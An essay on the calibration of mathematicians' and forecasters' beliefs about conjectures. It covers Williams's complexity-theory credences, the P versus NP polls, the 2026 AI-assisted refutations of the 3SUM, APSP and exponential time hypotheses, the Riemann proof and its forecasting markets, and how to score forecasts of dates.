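Mathematicians rarely publish numerical probabilities for conjectures. The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan noted in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) that there are polls on P versus NP but little data on other problems. Most of the evidence comes from complexity theory, where one researcher has published a list of probabilities and several standard assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

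### Williams's likelihoods and Fortnow's reply

In 2018 Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity". These are four of the entries:

| Statement | Williams's credence |
|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% |
| NC1 ≠ TC0 | 50% |
| NEXP ≠ EXP | 45% |
| NEXP ≠ coNEXP | 20% |

P ≠ NP means that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. TC0 and NC1 are classes of small circuits. TC0 circuits have a fixed number of layers, while NC1 circuits may get slightly deeper as the input grows. EXP and NEXP are versions of P and NP that allow exponentially more time. coNEXP is like NEXP, except that "no" answers have checkable proofs instead of "yes" answers.

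Williams explained the figures in an interview with Peterman, in *MIT Complexity Theorist*. He had first put P ≠ NP at about 75% and raised it after his college classmate Scott Aaronson protested. His main reason for doubt is that new algorithms keep surprising people, whereas proofs that no fast algorithm exists nearly always confirm what everyone expected. He has revised his own intuitions so often that he no longer trusts them much.

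Williams gives NEXP = coNEXP 80%, and his argument for it is more specific. If you know how many inputs of length n have the answer "yes", you can prove that a given input of that length has the answer "no" by listing that many others, each with a proof that its answer is "yes". The list is exponentially long, but NEXP allows that. The argument still needs a way to get the count, and Williams thinks an NEXP machine may be able to find it.

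Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, replied in *NP is Hard* (2018) that 20% for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". He compared arguing from past surprises to expecting your lottery ticket to win because other people have won. He wrote that most theorems went the way researchers expected, and that complexity theory had seen no surprise as big as its early ones since the early 1990s. He also found NEXP = coNEXP hard to believe, because it would give every tautology with a short description a fairly short proof. The two theorists were closer on NC1 and TC0, which Fortnow named as one of the pairs of classes most likely to be equal.

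Williams's figures are at least coherent. If NEXP differs from coNEXP, it also differs from EXP, and if NEXP differs from EXP, then P differs from NP. The three credences therefore have to rise in that order, and they do. All four questions are still open, so nobody can score these entries. Both men also argued from past surprises without having counted them.

### Three polls on P versus NP

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* published the results of the third poll alongside those of the first two.

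| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other or no answer | P ≠ NP, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 (9%) | 30 (30%) | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 (8%) | 14 (9%) | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 (12%) | 0 | 88% |

Judging by the last column, the rise from 61% to 88% probably doesn't reflect growing confidence that P ≠ NP, although *Guess Which Way?* (2024), another post on Lipton's blog, interprets it that way. Among people who chose a side, the share for P ≠ NP barely changed. In 2002, 22 people said they didn't know, and by 2019 nobody did, perhaps because Gasarch had moved the poll from email to a web form.

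Polls also record votes rather than credences, so we can't use them to judge whether a field is calibrated. Williams at 80% and Fortnow at nearly 100% would each count as one vote for P ≠ NP. Gasarch separated out respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem. Of these experts, 99% said P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others. On whether randomness can make algorithms much faster (the question of P versus BPP), 98% of the experts and 60% of the others said it can't.

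Some of the answers were incoherent. If P = NP, a sequence of harder complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy collapses into P. Of the ten people who believed P = NP and answered a question about the hierarchy, two said it does not collapse.

In the 2019 poll, Gasarch also asked those who believed P ≠ NP to imagine hearing from three eminent theorists that somebody had resolved the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 said they would switch to P = NP. Switching can be consistent with their earlier belief, because a single clever algorithm could prove P = NP overnight, while a proof of P ≠ NP looks very far off. Someone with 99% credence in P ≠ NP should switch if they think a resolution by tomorrow is more than 99 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. At Williams's 80%, the ratio need only exceed 4.

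### How 3SUM and shortest paths fell

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to 0. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP. Decades of work improved on these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, so researchers adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower the exponent 2 for 3SUM or 3 for APSP.

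These hypotheses became foundations of fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how fast problems can be solved. Researchers showed that a faster algorithm for any of dozens of other problems would give one for 3SUM or APSP, and took this as evidence that those other problems were hard too. 3SUM and APSP both reduce to the problem of deciding, for every link in a network with relatively few links, whether it belongs to a triangle. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) write in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that many researchers came to see this triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, "and the evidence seemed good".

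Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. It solves 3SUM on integers of moderate size in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995). Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Claude then verified the main results in Lean.

Researchers had reduced 3SUM to the triangle problem to show that the triangle problem was hard, but the new algorithm uses the same reduction to solve 3SUM quickly if the triangle problem turns out to be easy. Counting the triangles through chosen pairs of points amounts to computing chosen entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Computing the whole product is too slow, and so is computing each chosen entry separately. The new algorithm builds on Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm, which repeatedly splits the product into smaller ones, but it skips every branch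 that contributes only to unwanted entries.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this approach before with other algebraic identities and failed. Failed attempts by leading experts are part of the usual evidence that a problem is hard, but here the experts had been close to a solution. Researchers also had evidence against the hypotheses, because they knew that both problems were much easier in certain more powerful models of computation. This is not known for some other problems thought to be hard, such as the general form of satisfiability.

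The saving is so small that, even ignoring the enormous hidden constants, the new exponent would halve the time for 3SUM only on lists of more than 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376. The result doesn't refute the belief that nobody would ever solve 3SUM much faster in practice, but a person who gave 95% to the hypothesis as stated has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.0.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not extend their result to any k above 3 in k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers that add up to 0. They suggested a structural reason for the difficulty. Within weeks, in November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for 3SUM and refuted the k-SUM hypothesis for every odd k.

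### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A more famous assumption was disproved later in October. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list, where each rule mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is ...". Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time needed to solve it grows at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above 0. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The strong version, SETH, is roughly that as the rules get longer, one can do hardly better than trying all 2^n settings.

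On 17 October 2026 OpenAI posted a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed ten days later with a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model and formally proved in Lean. Because SETH implies ETH, SETH is also false. According to 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, OpenAI had asked Williams to lead outside work on checking and explaining its result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi.

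Gasarch's polls did not ask about the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) or its strong form (SETH), so nobody knows how surprised researchers should have been. Paul Beame, a respondent in 2019, thought it plausible that SETH was false even though P ≠ NP, and suggested that the next poll ask about both hypotheses. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes an "initial shock" and estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published results relied on ETH.

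However, researchers can rely on a hypothesis without believing it. A theorem that begins "if ETH holds" is true whether or not ETH holds. Williams recalls Impagliazzo stressing that SETH's proposers had deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture, because they wanted a statement at the edge of what people understood. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say of their field's assumptions that "the hypotheses were made to be tested."

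Williams did fairly well. Before the refutation, he told Peterman that he was on the record as not believing SETH, which Peterman described as a minority opinion. Any credence below 50% gives a Brier score under 0.25 for SETH. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so if he was coherent, his credence in ETH was no higher than his 80% for P ≠ NP. His Brier score for ETH is therefore at most 0.64, compared with 0.90 for somebody at 95%. However, he said that he disbelieved SETH partly because trying to refute it gave him good ideas for other problems, and that its truth was almost irrelevant to him.

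The refutation of ETH should also change credences in P ≠ NP. Suppose a coherent person gave p to P ≠ NP and e to ETH. On learning only that ETH is false, they should give P ≠ NP a credence of

(p − e)/(1 − e).

If the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) were refuted, someone who had assigned 99% to P ≠ NP and 90% to ETH should lower their probability for P ≠ NP to 90%, and someone who had assigned 80% and 60% should lower it to 50%. Among people who start with the same probability for P ≠ NP, the drop is largest for those who gave ETH nearly the same probability.

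But people also learned how narrowly ETH failed. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, extracted the constants from one of OpenAI's proofs. When there are at most a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees an improvement on trying every setting only if the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Brunner and colleagues show that much of the old theory still holds under a weaker hypothesis, which rules out only algorithms whose exponent is a power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. A person who had expected ETH to fail by a wide margin, if it failed at all, should lower their credence in P ≠ NP by less than the formula gives.

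The refutations of October 2026 do not show that most hardness hypotheses are false. An algorithm can refute such a hypothesis, but nobody knows how to prove one, so nearly all the settled ones will be false whatever the proportion among the rest. The refutations were also not independent. A single algorithm refuted the hypotheses about 3SUM, APSP and several related problems, and the refutation of ETH also refuted SETH and, as *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out, an older hypothesis by Alman and Vassilevska Williams themselves. For judging calibration, these refutations are closer to two observations than to a dozen. They do count against Fortnow's view that the age of large surprises was over.

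### Wagers between mathematicians

Mathematicians sometimes bet on conjectures, but they seldom state odds. The best-known example concerns regular graphs, which are networks where every point has the same number of links. Ramanujan graphs are regular graphs that are about as well connected as such a network can be. In the late 1980s, Noga Alon reportedly bet Peter Sarnak that nearly all large random regular graphs are Ramanujan, while Sarnak bet that hardly any are. In 2024, Jiaoyang Huang, Theo McKenzie and Horng-Tzer Yau proved that about 69% are, so both were wrong.

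No odds for this bet are on record, but it illustrates a mistake that a scoring rule would have exposed. An onlooker who gave each man a 50% chance of being right would have seemed neutral, but would have assigned zero probability to the true outcome, that neither was right. A log score over the three possibilities (nearly all, hardly any, or something in between) would have given that onlooker an infinite penalty.

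In another famous wager, Aaronson promised in 2010 to add $200,000 to the million-dollar Clay prize if Vinay Deolalikar won it for his newly announced proof that P ≠ NP. Aaronson believes that P ≠ NP and was betting only that this proof would fail, which it soon did. The outcome is evidence of good judgement about manuscripts, but it doesn't show whether his credence in P ≠ NP is right.

### Famous conjectures and faulty proofs

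The combinatorialist Igor Pak argued in a 2020 blog post, "What if they are all wrong?", that mathematicians are too ready to believe famous conjectures and should put more effort into refuting them. If few people look for counterexamples, the failure to find one is weak evidence that a conjecture is true. Two examples from his own field offer some support. Borsuk's conjecture, about cutting shapes into smaller pieces, dates from 1933, and Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai refuted it only in 1993. Hedetniemi's conjecture, about colouring networks, lasted from 1966 until 2019, when Yaroslav Shitov refuted it in three pages. *Guess Which Way?*, however, gives the four-colour theorem as a case where most people had guessed correctly. These examples don't show how often mathematicians guess correctly, because people choose which cases to remember.

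The essayist Gwern Branwen has collected evidence on the related question of how often published mathematics is wrong, and concludes that proofs often contain errors but the theorems usually turn out to be true. For example, Gian-Carlo Rota recounted that Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers for publication. She could fix every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis.

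Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of published proofs have a serious gap and that 5% of the theorems those faulty proofs claim to prove are false. A reader should then assign a probability of 80% to a typical proof being correct and 99% to its theorem being true. Mathematicians who write down a theorem have usually tested it on examples and seen several reasons for it to be true, and this evidence remains when one step of the proof fails. This record is also somewhat biased, since a false theorem that nobody uses may go unnoticed.

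Gwern's conclusion gives little reason to reject Pak's, because good judgement about theorems need not carry over to conjectures. Whoever published a theorem believed they had a complete argument for it, whereas everyone who has tried to prove a famous conjecture has failed, possibly because it is false.

*Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (Barak, 2012) defends holding such beliefs anyway. Problems like P versus NP may stay open for decades, and Barak warns that researchers won't learn the truth about computation any faster by discarding all evidence short of a proof. He tends to agree with Aaronson that in any other science, P ≠ NP would by now have been declared a law of nature. The events of 2026 don't refute this, but they show that the same kind of evidence, decades of failure to find a faster algorithm, had also supported ETH and the hypotheses about 3SUM and APSP. Those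 hypotheses made much more precise claims than P ≠ NP, and the evidence could not distinguish an exponent of 2 from one of 1.9992.

### A study that would settle the question

None of this shows whether mathematicians are calibrated. The polls recorded votes, the wagers lacked odds, and Williams's list comes from one person in one field. The statements that can be scored are few, related to one another, and mostly of a kind that can only be refuted.

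A proper study would draw its statements at random from a fixed list, such as a published collection of open problems, so that nobody could pick the conjectures that later make experts look good or bad. Specialists would give a probability that each statement is true, without conferring. Half would see the statement and half its negation, to reveal any tendency to favour whatever the question asserts. For hypotheses about running times, the researchers would also ask about a looser version, such as whether any algorithm for 3SUM takes fewer than n^1.9 steps, to separate specialists who were wrong about the substance from those who were only slightly wrong.

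The study would need a few hundred settled statements. If a group of mathematicians says 90% and only 80% of those statements are true, about 85 independent statements are enough to detect the difference four times out of five. If they say 99% and only 97% are true, it takes nearly 300. Statements settled by the same argument should count as one.

Until recently, collecting that many could have taken a lifetime. But if specialists had recorded their credences in the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave its model, researchers could have scored more than 200 of them at once using the papers of October 2026. The sample would still be biased towards statements that are easy to settle. To measure this bias, the researchers could also ask about lemmas from unpublished papers, some of them altered to make them false. The papers' authors would already have the proofs and refutations, so every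 lemma could be scored. If the specialists were calibrated on the lemmas but seemed overconfident about the open problems, they might judge open problems worse, or the false ones might be easier to settle. To find out which, the researchers could follow the unsettled problems for years and check whether the apparent overconfidence shrank as the harder ones were settled.

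## Forecasts of when conjectures will be settled

Forecasting platforms collect numerical probabilities with dates attached, which the polls and wagers lacked. Most of their questions are about when somebody will settle a conjecture, and only a few are about whether it is true. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has posted both kinds of question about the Riemann hypothesis. In December 2024, the 63 people who had answered *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave it a 92% chance of being true, conditional on somebody settling it by 2100. That forecast now has a log score of 0.08. The site's forecasts of the date did much worse, though how much worse depends on how we score a date.

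### Scoring a date

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters predict when an AI system will settle one of them on its own and have the result published in a journal. At one point they gave a 39.3% probability to dates before 2030 and 7.4% to dates after 2070, with a median of December 2033.

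One way to score such a forecast is by its density f(t), the probability per year that the forecaster assigns around date t. If the event happens at time T, the score is −ln f(T). Measuring time in days instead of years adds ln 365, or about 5.9, to everyone's score, so only differences between forecasters' scores are meaningful.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses every possible deadline. Let F(t) be the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by date t, and let v(t) be 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. For each deadline, (F(t) − v(t))² is an ordinary Brier score, and the CRPS adds these up over time:

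CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − v(t))² dt.

The score is measured in years. A forecaster who is certain of one date scores the number of years by which they missed. A platform has to end the sum at some final date, because otherwise a forecaster who gives even 5% to "never" would get an infinite penalty.

A platform can also ask a separate yes-or-no question about each deadline. The table applies all three methods to imaginary forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, dated 19 November 2026, the day before Alpöge announced the proof. "Constant rate" means that the chance of a proof is the same in every year that the hypothesis remains open.

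| Forecast | Log density, per year | CRPS, in years | Log score for "by the end of 2026" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some day in 2027, all equally likely | infinite | 0.45 | infinite |
| Constant rate, median May 2035 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Certainly in May 2035 | infinite | 8.5 | infinite |
| Constant rate, median 117 years away | 5.1 | 84 | 7.3 |

The forecaster who chose 2027 was wrong by six weeks and has the best CRPS, but gets an infinite penalty under the other two methods. Unlike log density, the CRPS gives credit for a near miss, but it is also very sensitive to how much probability a forecaster puts on the distant future.

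Forecasts with separate deadlines are the easiest to score while a problem remains open. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users about a solution before July 2025. The 73 forecasters settled on 1%, no AI system succeeded, and the log score was 0.01. However, one proof resolves every later deadline as "yes" at once, so a scorer who treats those deadlines as separate tests counts the same event repeatedly.

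### How long conjectures have lasted

A forecaster with no special knowledge of a conjecture can start from how long other conjectures have stayed open. In December 2010, *New Scientist* published an estimate that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024, based on the waiting times of 18 solved problems. Leaving out unsolved problems makes waits look too short. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) therefore used 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them settled by January 2012 and 84 still open.

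Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. This growth makes waits look short, because most conjectures are recent, and a recent conjecture can only have been settled after a short wait. If every conjecture had a 1% chance of being settled each year, the true average wait would be 100 years. But with 2% growth, the conjectures already settled would have waited only 33 years on average, and about two-thirds of all conjectures would still be open. In the sample they fitted, 80 of 122 were open.

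A settlement rate of 1% a year fitted their data reasonably well, but so did three other kinds of curve, and they had too few conjectures to choose between them. The list also seemed to omit many conjectures that were settled within a few decades, since a problem usually has to stay open for a while to become famous. They concluded that they could not infer anything meaningful from the data about how waiting times are distributed.

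Hisano and Sornette nevertheless offered a best guess of 41% that P versus NP would be settled by 2024. The problem is still open, so that guess gets a log score of 0.53, compared with 0.69 for the magazine's 50%. They do not show how they reached 41%, but a rate of 1% a year gives that figure for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years. Applying the same rate to the remaining twelve gives only 11%, which would have scored 0.12.

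Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a similar study by the research group AI Impacts, which collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The study used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that handles patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each age, the estimator calculates what fraction of the conjectures still open at that age stayed open through the next time step. Multiplying these fractions up to a given age gives the share of conjectures still open at that age. An unresolved conjecture therefore contributes evidence for as long as it has been open.

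Conjectures were solved at a close to constant rate of 0.59% a year, a half-life of 117 years. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year gives a half-life of 69 years. Both studies used Wikipedia, so much of this gap probably comes from differences in their methods. Bergal also warns that the estimated half-life may be too short if people remember old conjectures better when somebody solved them, or too long if conjectures become famous for being hard.

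### Sempere's test of Laplace's rule

In November 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere began a test of a simpler method, Laplace's rule of succession. After T trials with S successes, the rule gives the next trial a (S + 1)/(T + 2) chance of success. If each year counts as a trial, a conjecture that has been open for n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of falling in the next one. Multiplying the chances of survival over m years gives a total chance of

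m/(n + m + 1)

that somebody settles it in that time. For the Riemann hypothesis, which was 163 years old in 2022, the chance over five years was 5/169, or 3%. For a conjecture from 2002 it was 5/26, or 19%. Unlike a half-life, the rule treats long resistance as evidence that a problem is hard.

Epoch AI points out that the forecast depends on the unit of time. A new conjecture has a 50% chance of being settled within a year if each trial is a year, but 92% if each trial is a month. The difference shrinks as a conjecture ages, and for the Riemann hypothesis in 2022 both units gave 0.61% for the following year.

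Sempere's dataset, *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022), starts from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems on 1 November 2022. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, Sempere's post on the blog Measure is unceasing, uses 206 of these conjectures to predict how many will be settled.

| Period | 90% range | 98% range |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, to November 2025 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
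| Five years, to November 2027 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| Ten years, to November 2032 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

Scoring these predictions would require checking all 206 entries. Without that count, OpenAI's release of October 2026 gives a rough idea of how accurate the five-year prediction may be. The company's model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, and the same share of Sempere's list would be 12 conjectures. If 11 others, the middle of the three-year range, had been settled by November 2025, the total would be 23. Anything else that mathematicians or machines settle between then and November 2027 would probably bring it above 24. But conjectures with their own Wikipedia pages may be harder than the average problem OpenAI chose, so the real share could be well under 6%.

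Sempere planned to become more sceptical of Laplace's rule if a count fell outside the 99% range, and perhaps to adjust the rule by adding imaginary past trials until it matched the first three years. The adjusted rule would then be tested at five and ten years. The three-year period ended before the AI results of autumn 2026, but the five-year period includes them, so an adjustment that worked for ordinary mathematical progress could still fail in 2027.

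### The Riemann hypothesis

isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, posed a Metaculus question whose page also listed related forecasts. In November 2025 these gave a median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. By July 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the site's projection was in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was about 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month earlier.

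Mowshowitz also describes a screenshot in which a Claude model gave a proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". This looks absurd in hindsight, but it was almost exactly the historical base rate. With a half-life of 117 years, the chance of a proof in 40 days is

1 − 2^(−40/(117 × 365)) = 0.065%.

Laplace's rule gives the same answer. In 2026 the hypothesis was 167 years old, so its chance of being settled in the next year was 1/169, or 0.59%, which is 0.065% when scaled to 40 days.

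| Forecast for 40 days | Log score, if proved | Log score, if not | Brier score, if proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (the Claude model) | 7.6 | 0.0005 | 0.999 |
| 0.065% (117-year half-life) | 7.3 | 0.0006 | 0.999 |
| 0.9% (constant rate, median 2035) | 4.7 | 0.009 | 0.982 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 0.020 | 0.960 |

A forecaster who said 2% beat the Claude model, which said 0.05%, by 3.7 points on the log score, but would have lost 0.02 points to it in every window without a proof. It takes 187 such losses to cancel the gain, so a forecaster who had said 2% for every 40-day window since 2006 would be about level with one who had always said 0.05%.

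The event is some evidence for the 2% forecast, because it was 40 times as likely under that forecast as under the Claude model's. If we had given the 2% forecaster a 1% chance of having the right probability and the model a 99% chance, we should now raise the 1% to about 29%. That is a large change for a single observation, but the model's figure is still the more likely of the two to be right. A better criticism of the model is that it did not use evidence available at the time.

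Some of that evidence was public. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis when asked to try, but had found a new result about the zeta function. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's October release contained two different proofs of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Neither result made a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis likely by December, but a forecaster who knew of them had good reason to assign a probability above the rate for an average year since 1859.

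Mowshowitz thinks the model's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved within 40 days unless something has happened. If they are a hundred times as likely to ask when a proof has just appeared or is about to, the question alone should raise the probability from 0.065% to about 6%, which gives a log score of 2.8.

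### Stale forecasts and shared failures

The Metaculus date has a different weakness, which is that many users enter a forecast and rarely update it. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that up-to-date forecasters expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, though nowhere near as soon as 2026. Suppose 21 people have forecast a date and only seven of them return after important news. Even if all seven move their forecasts to next year, the median will be the fourth-earliest of the fourteen old forecasts. A platform can reduce this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight. A researcher who wants to judge the forecasters should also check when each person last updated.

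In November 2025 the Metaculus medians were May 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics, December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP. On a separate question, the median for the next solution of any Millennium problem was September 2031. These dates are surprisingly consistent if the problems are solved independently at constant rates. The rates then add, so if the other three open problems had similar medians, the median for the first solution would be July 2031.

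The assumption of independence was the weak point. If one advance in AI makes many problems easier at once, several may fall within months of each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will become good enough next year to settle 30% of famous conjectures, and a 90% chance that the old rate of 0.6% continues. The right probability for each conjecture is then

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.6% = 3.5%.

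If a forecaster gives each of 100 conjectures a 3.5% chance of being settled, the expected number settled is three or four. But if the outcomes are linked, there might be a 90% chance that hardly any are settled and a 10% chance that about 30 are. The forecaster would seem to have exaggerated in the first case and to have been far too cautious in the second, even though the probabilities were correct in both. For the same reason, Sempere's ranges are too narrow if the outcomes of the 206 conjectures are linked.

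This also limits what we can learn from a platform's overall calibration on mathematics questions. Years of low forecasts for conjectures that stayed open would produce an excellent record but little evidence of how well the forecasters had judged the chance of a sudden change. Measuring that would require questions from several such changes, including some that people expected but that never happened. Scoring each year's questions separately would at least keep readers from counting one exceptional autumn as hundreds of independent results.

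### P versus NP after the Riemann proof

Kalshi is an exchange where people bet real money on future events. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Patrick McKenzie reported that Kalshi's price for somebody resolving P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but thinks 5% was too low.

A rise from 5% to 50% can be coherent. The odds go from 1:19 to 1:1, so the news must be 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be settled before 2028 as if it won't. Suppose a trader had given a Riemann proof that autumn a 20% chance if P versus NP would be settled before 2028, and a 1% chance if it wouldn't. That trader would have been right to move from 5% to 51%, and would have given the Riemann proof about a 2% chance overall.

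The prices for different deadlines are harder to defend. With 37 days of 2026 left, the market gave a 16% chance of a verified solution to P versus NP before 2027. If the price for a solution before 2028 was about 50%, traders were giving a 40% chance of one during 2027, assuming none came in 2026. If the pace implied for those 37 days had continued, that chance would have been 82%. Traders were therefore treating the last weeks of 2026 as unusually promising.

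That would make sense if traders suspected that someone had an unannounced solution. Alpöge obtained the Riemann proof on 16 November and released it on 20 November, so for four days a few people knew the answer to a question that forecasters still expected to be settled in the 2030s. Mowshowitz thinks the 16% is too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low. P versus NP is still open, so nobody can score these prices yet.

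### What counts as a solution

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the 17 million lines of code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. This is enough to settle a question about whether a correct proof exists, but many forecasting questions depend on something else.

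| Question | What it requires | Does the Riemann proof settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, on AI and the Millennium problems | An AI system operating independently, and a peer-reviewed journal | Not yet, and perhaps never, because Alpöge guided Claude |
| Manifold, on the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | Peer review and a prestigious journal | Not yet |
| Kalshi, on the next Millennium Prize | An official award by the Clay Mathematics Institute | Not yet |

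Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* shows that the Manifold market gave 75% to "no proof" in February 2026. A trader who bought "no proof" could win even if someone finds a proof, if a suitable journal takes too long to referee it.

Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gives Kalshi's June 2026 prices for an award as 3% before 2027, 13% before 2028, 33% before 2029, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035. If the Clay Mathematics Institute makes no award in the last weeks of 2026, the 3% forecast will have a log score of 0.03. The same forecast would have scored 3.5 if the question had asked whether somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis or solve another Millennium problem before 2027.

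An award this year is very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of 4 December, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called the announcement one of "enormous historic significance" but neither made an award nor ruled one out. It said that the institute's rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and that the institute would follow the effort to reach a rigorous human understanding of the proof. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying of the prize, "We haven't decided." In its coverage of an earlier claim by Michael Atiyah, VICE reported that a proof must withstand two years of scrutiny before it can win. A forecaster estimating the probability of an award therefore had to predict a committee's decisions as well as mathematical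 progress.

The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, is even more awkward. Scientific American describes the problem as solved in the form the Clay institute gave it, but the solution depends on an outside force pushing the fluid, and many experts had imagined the problem without one. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have since announced a version with no outside force. Kalshi's rules are a further complication because they require a positive proof and exclude counterexamples. The new results show that a smooth flow can break down. Proving this counts as a solution under the institute's rules, but a trader could also call it a counterexample to the claim that flows always stay smooth.

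Question writers could avoid most of these disputes by asking separately about a program checking a complete formal proof of a named statement, a journal publishing a proof, and the institute awarding the prize. A forecaster who expected the formal check in 2026 and the prize in 2030 would get credit for both judgements.

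## How well AI models know what they can prove

Forecasting platforms take years to collect a few hundred probabilities about mathematics. An AI system can produce thousands in a day, and its answers can often be checked by a program, so scoring rules are easier to apply to AI systems than to mathematicians. But the probabilities come from different parts of these systems and do not all estimate the same thing.

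### Where the probabilities come from

Some AI systems prove theorems by searching through possible steps in a formal language such as Lean. There are too many steps to try them all, so the program has to estimate which ones are promising. HyperTree Proof Search, which Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Meta published in 2022, used a neural network trained on the results of earlier searches. For each goal (a statement still to be proved), the network estimated the probability that the system could prove it. If a step split a goal into two smaller goals with estimates of 80% and 50%, the program multiplied them and valued the step at 40%, because it had to prove both goals.

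This kind of estimate is the probability that the prover will succeed, not the probability that the statement is true. A false statement should get a value near 0, but so should a true one that is much too hard for the prover. Suppose the network gives 2% to a conjecture and 1% to its negation. These values are coherent because the other 97% is the probability that the prover settles neither. As with the price of a called-off bet, dividing 2% by the 3% total gives the probability that the conjecture is true (about 67%) only if the prover is equally likely to settle it whether it is true or false.

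AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, uses a network that estimates how many more steps a proof will take, not the probability of finding one. If a goal has split into several, the estimate counts only the longest remaining branch. A researcher can compare an estimate of 12 steps with the actual number, but must find out how often the system proves goals with that estimate before applying the Brier or log score.

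Language models can state a confidence in words, such as "85% sure that the answer is 17". For a problem with a numerical answer, the stated confidence is the probability that a statement is true, and the answer may be right even if the reasoning is wrong. For a written proof, it is the probability that the proof is valid. A stated confidence can also be a forecast, like the 0.05% that a Claude model gave for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days.

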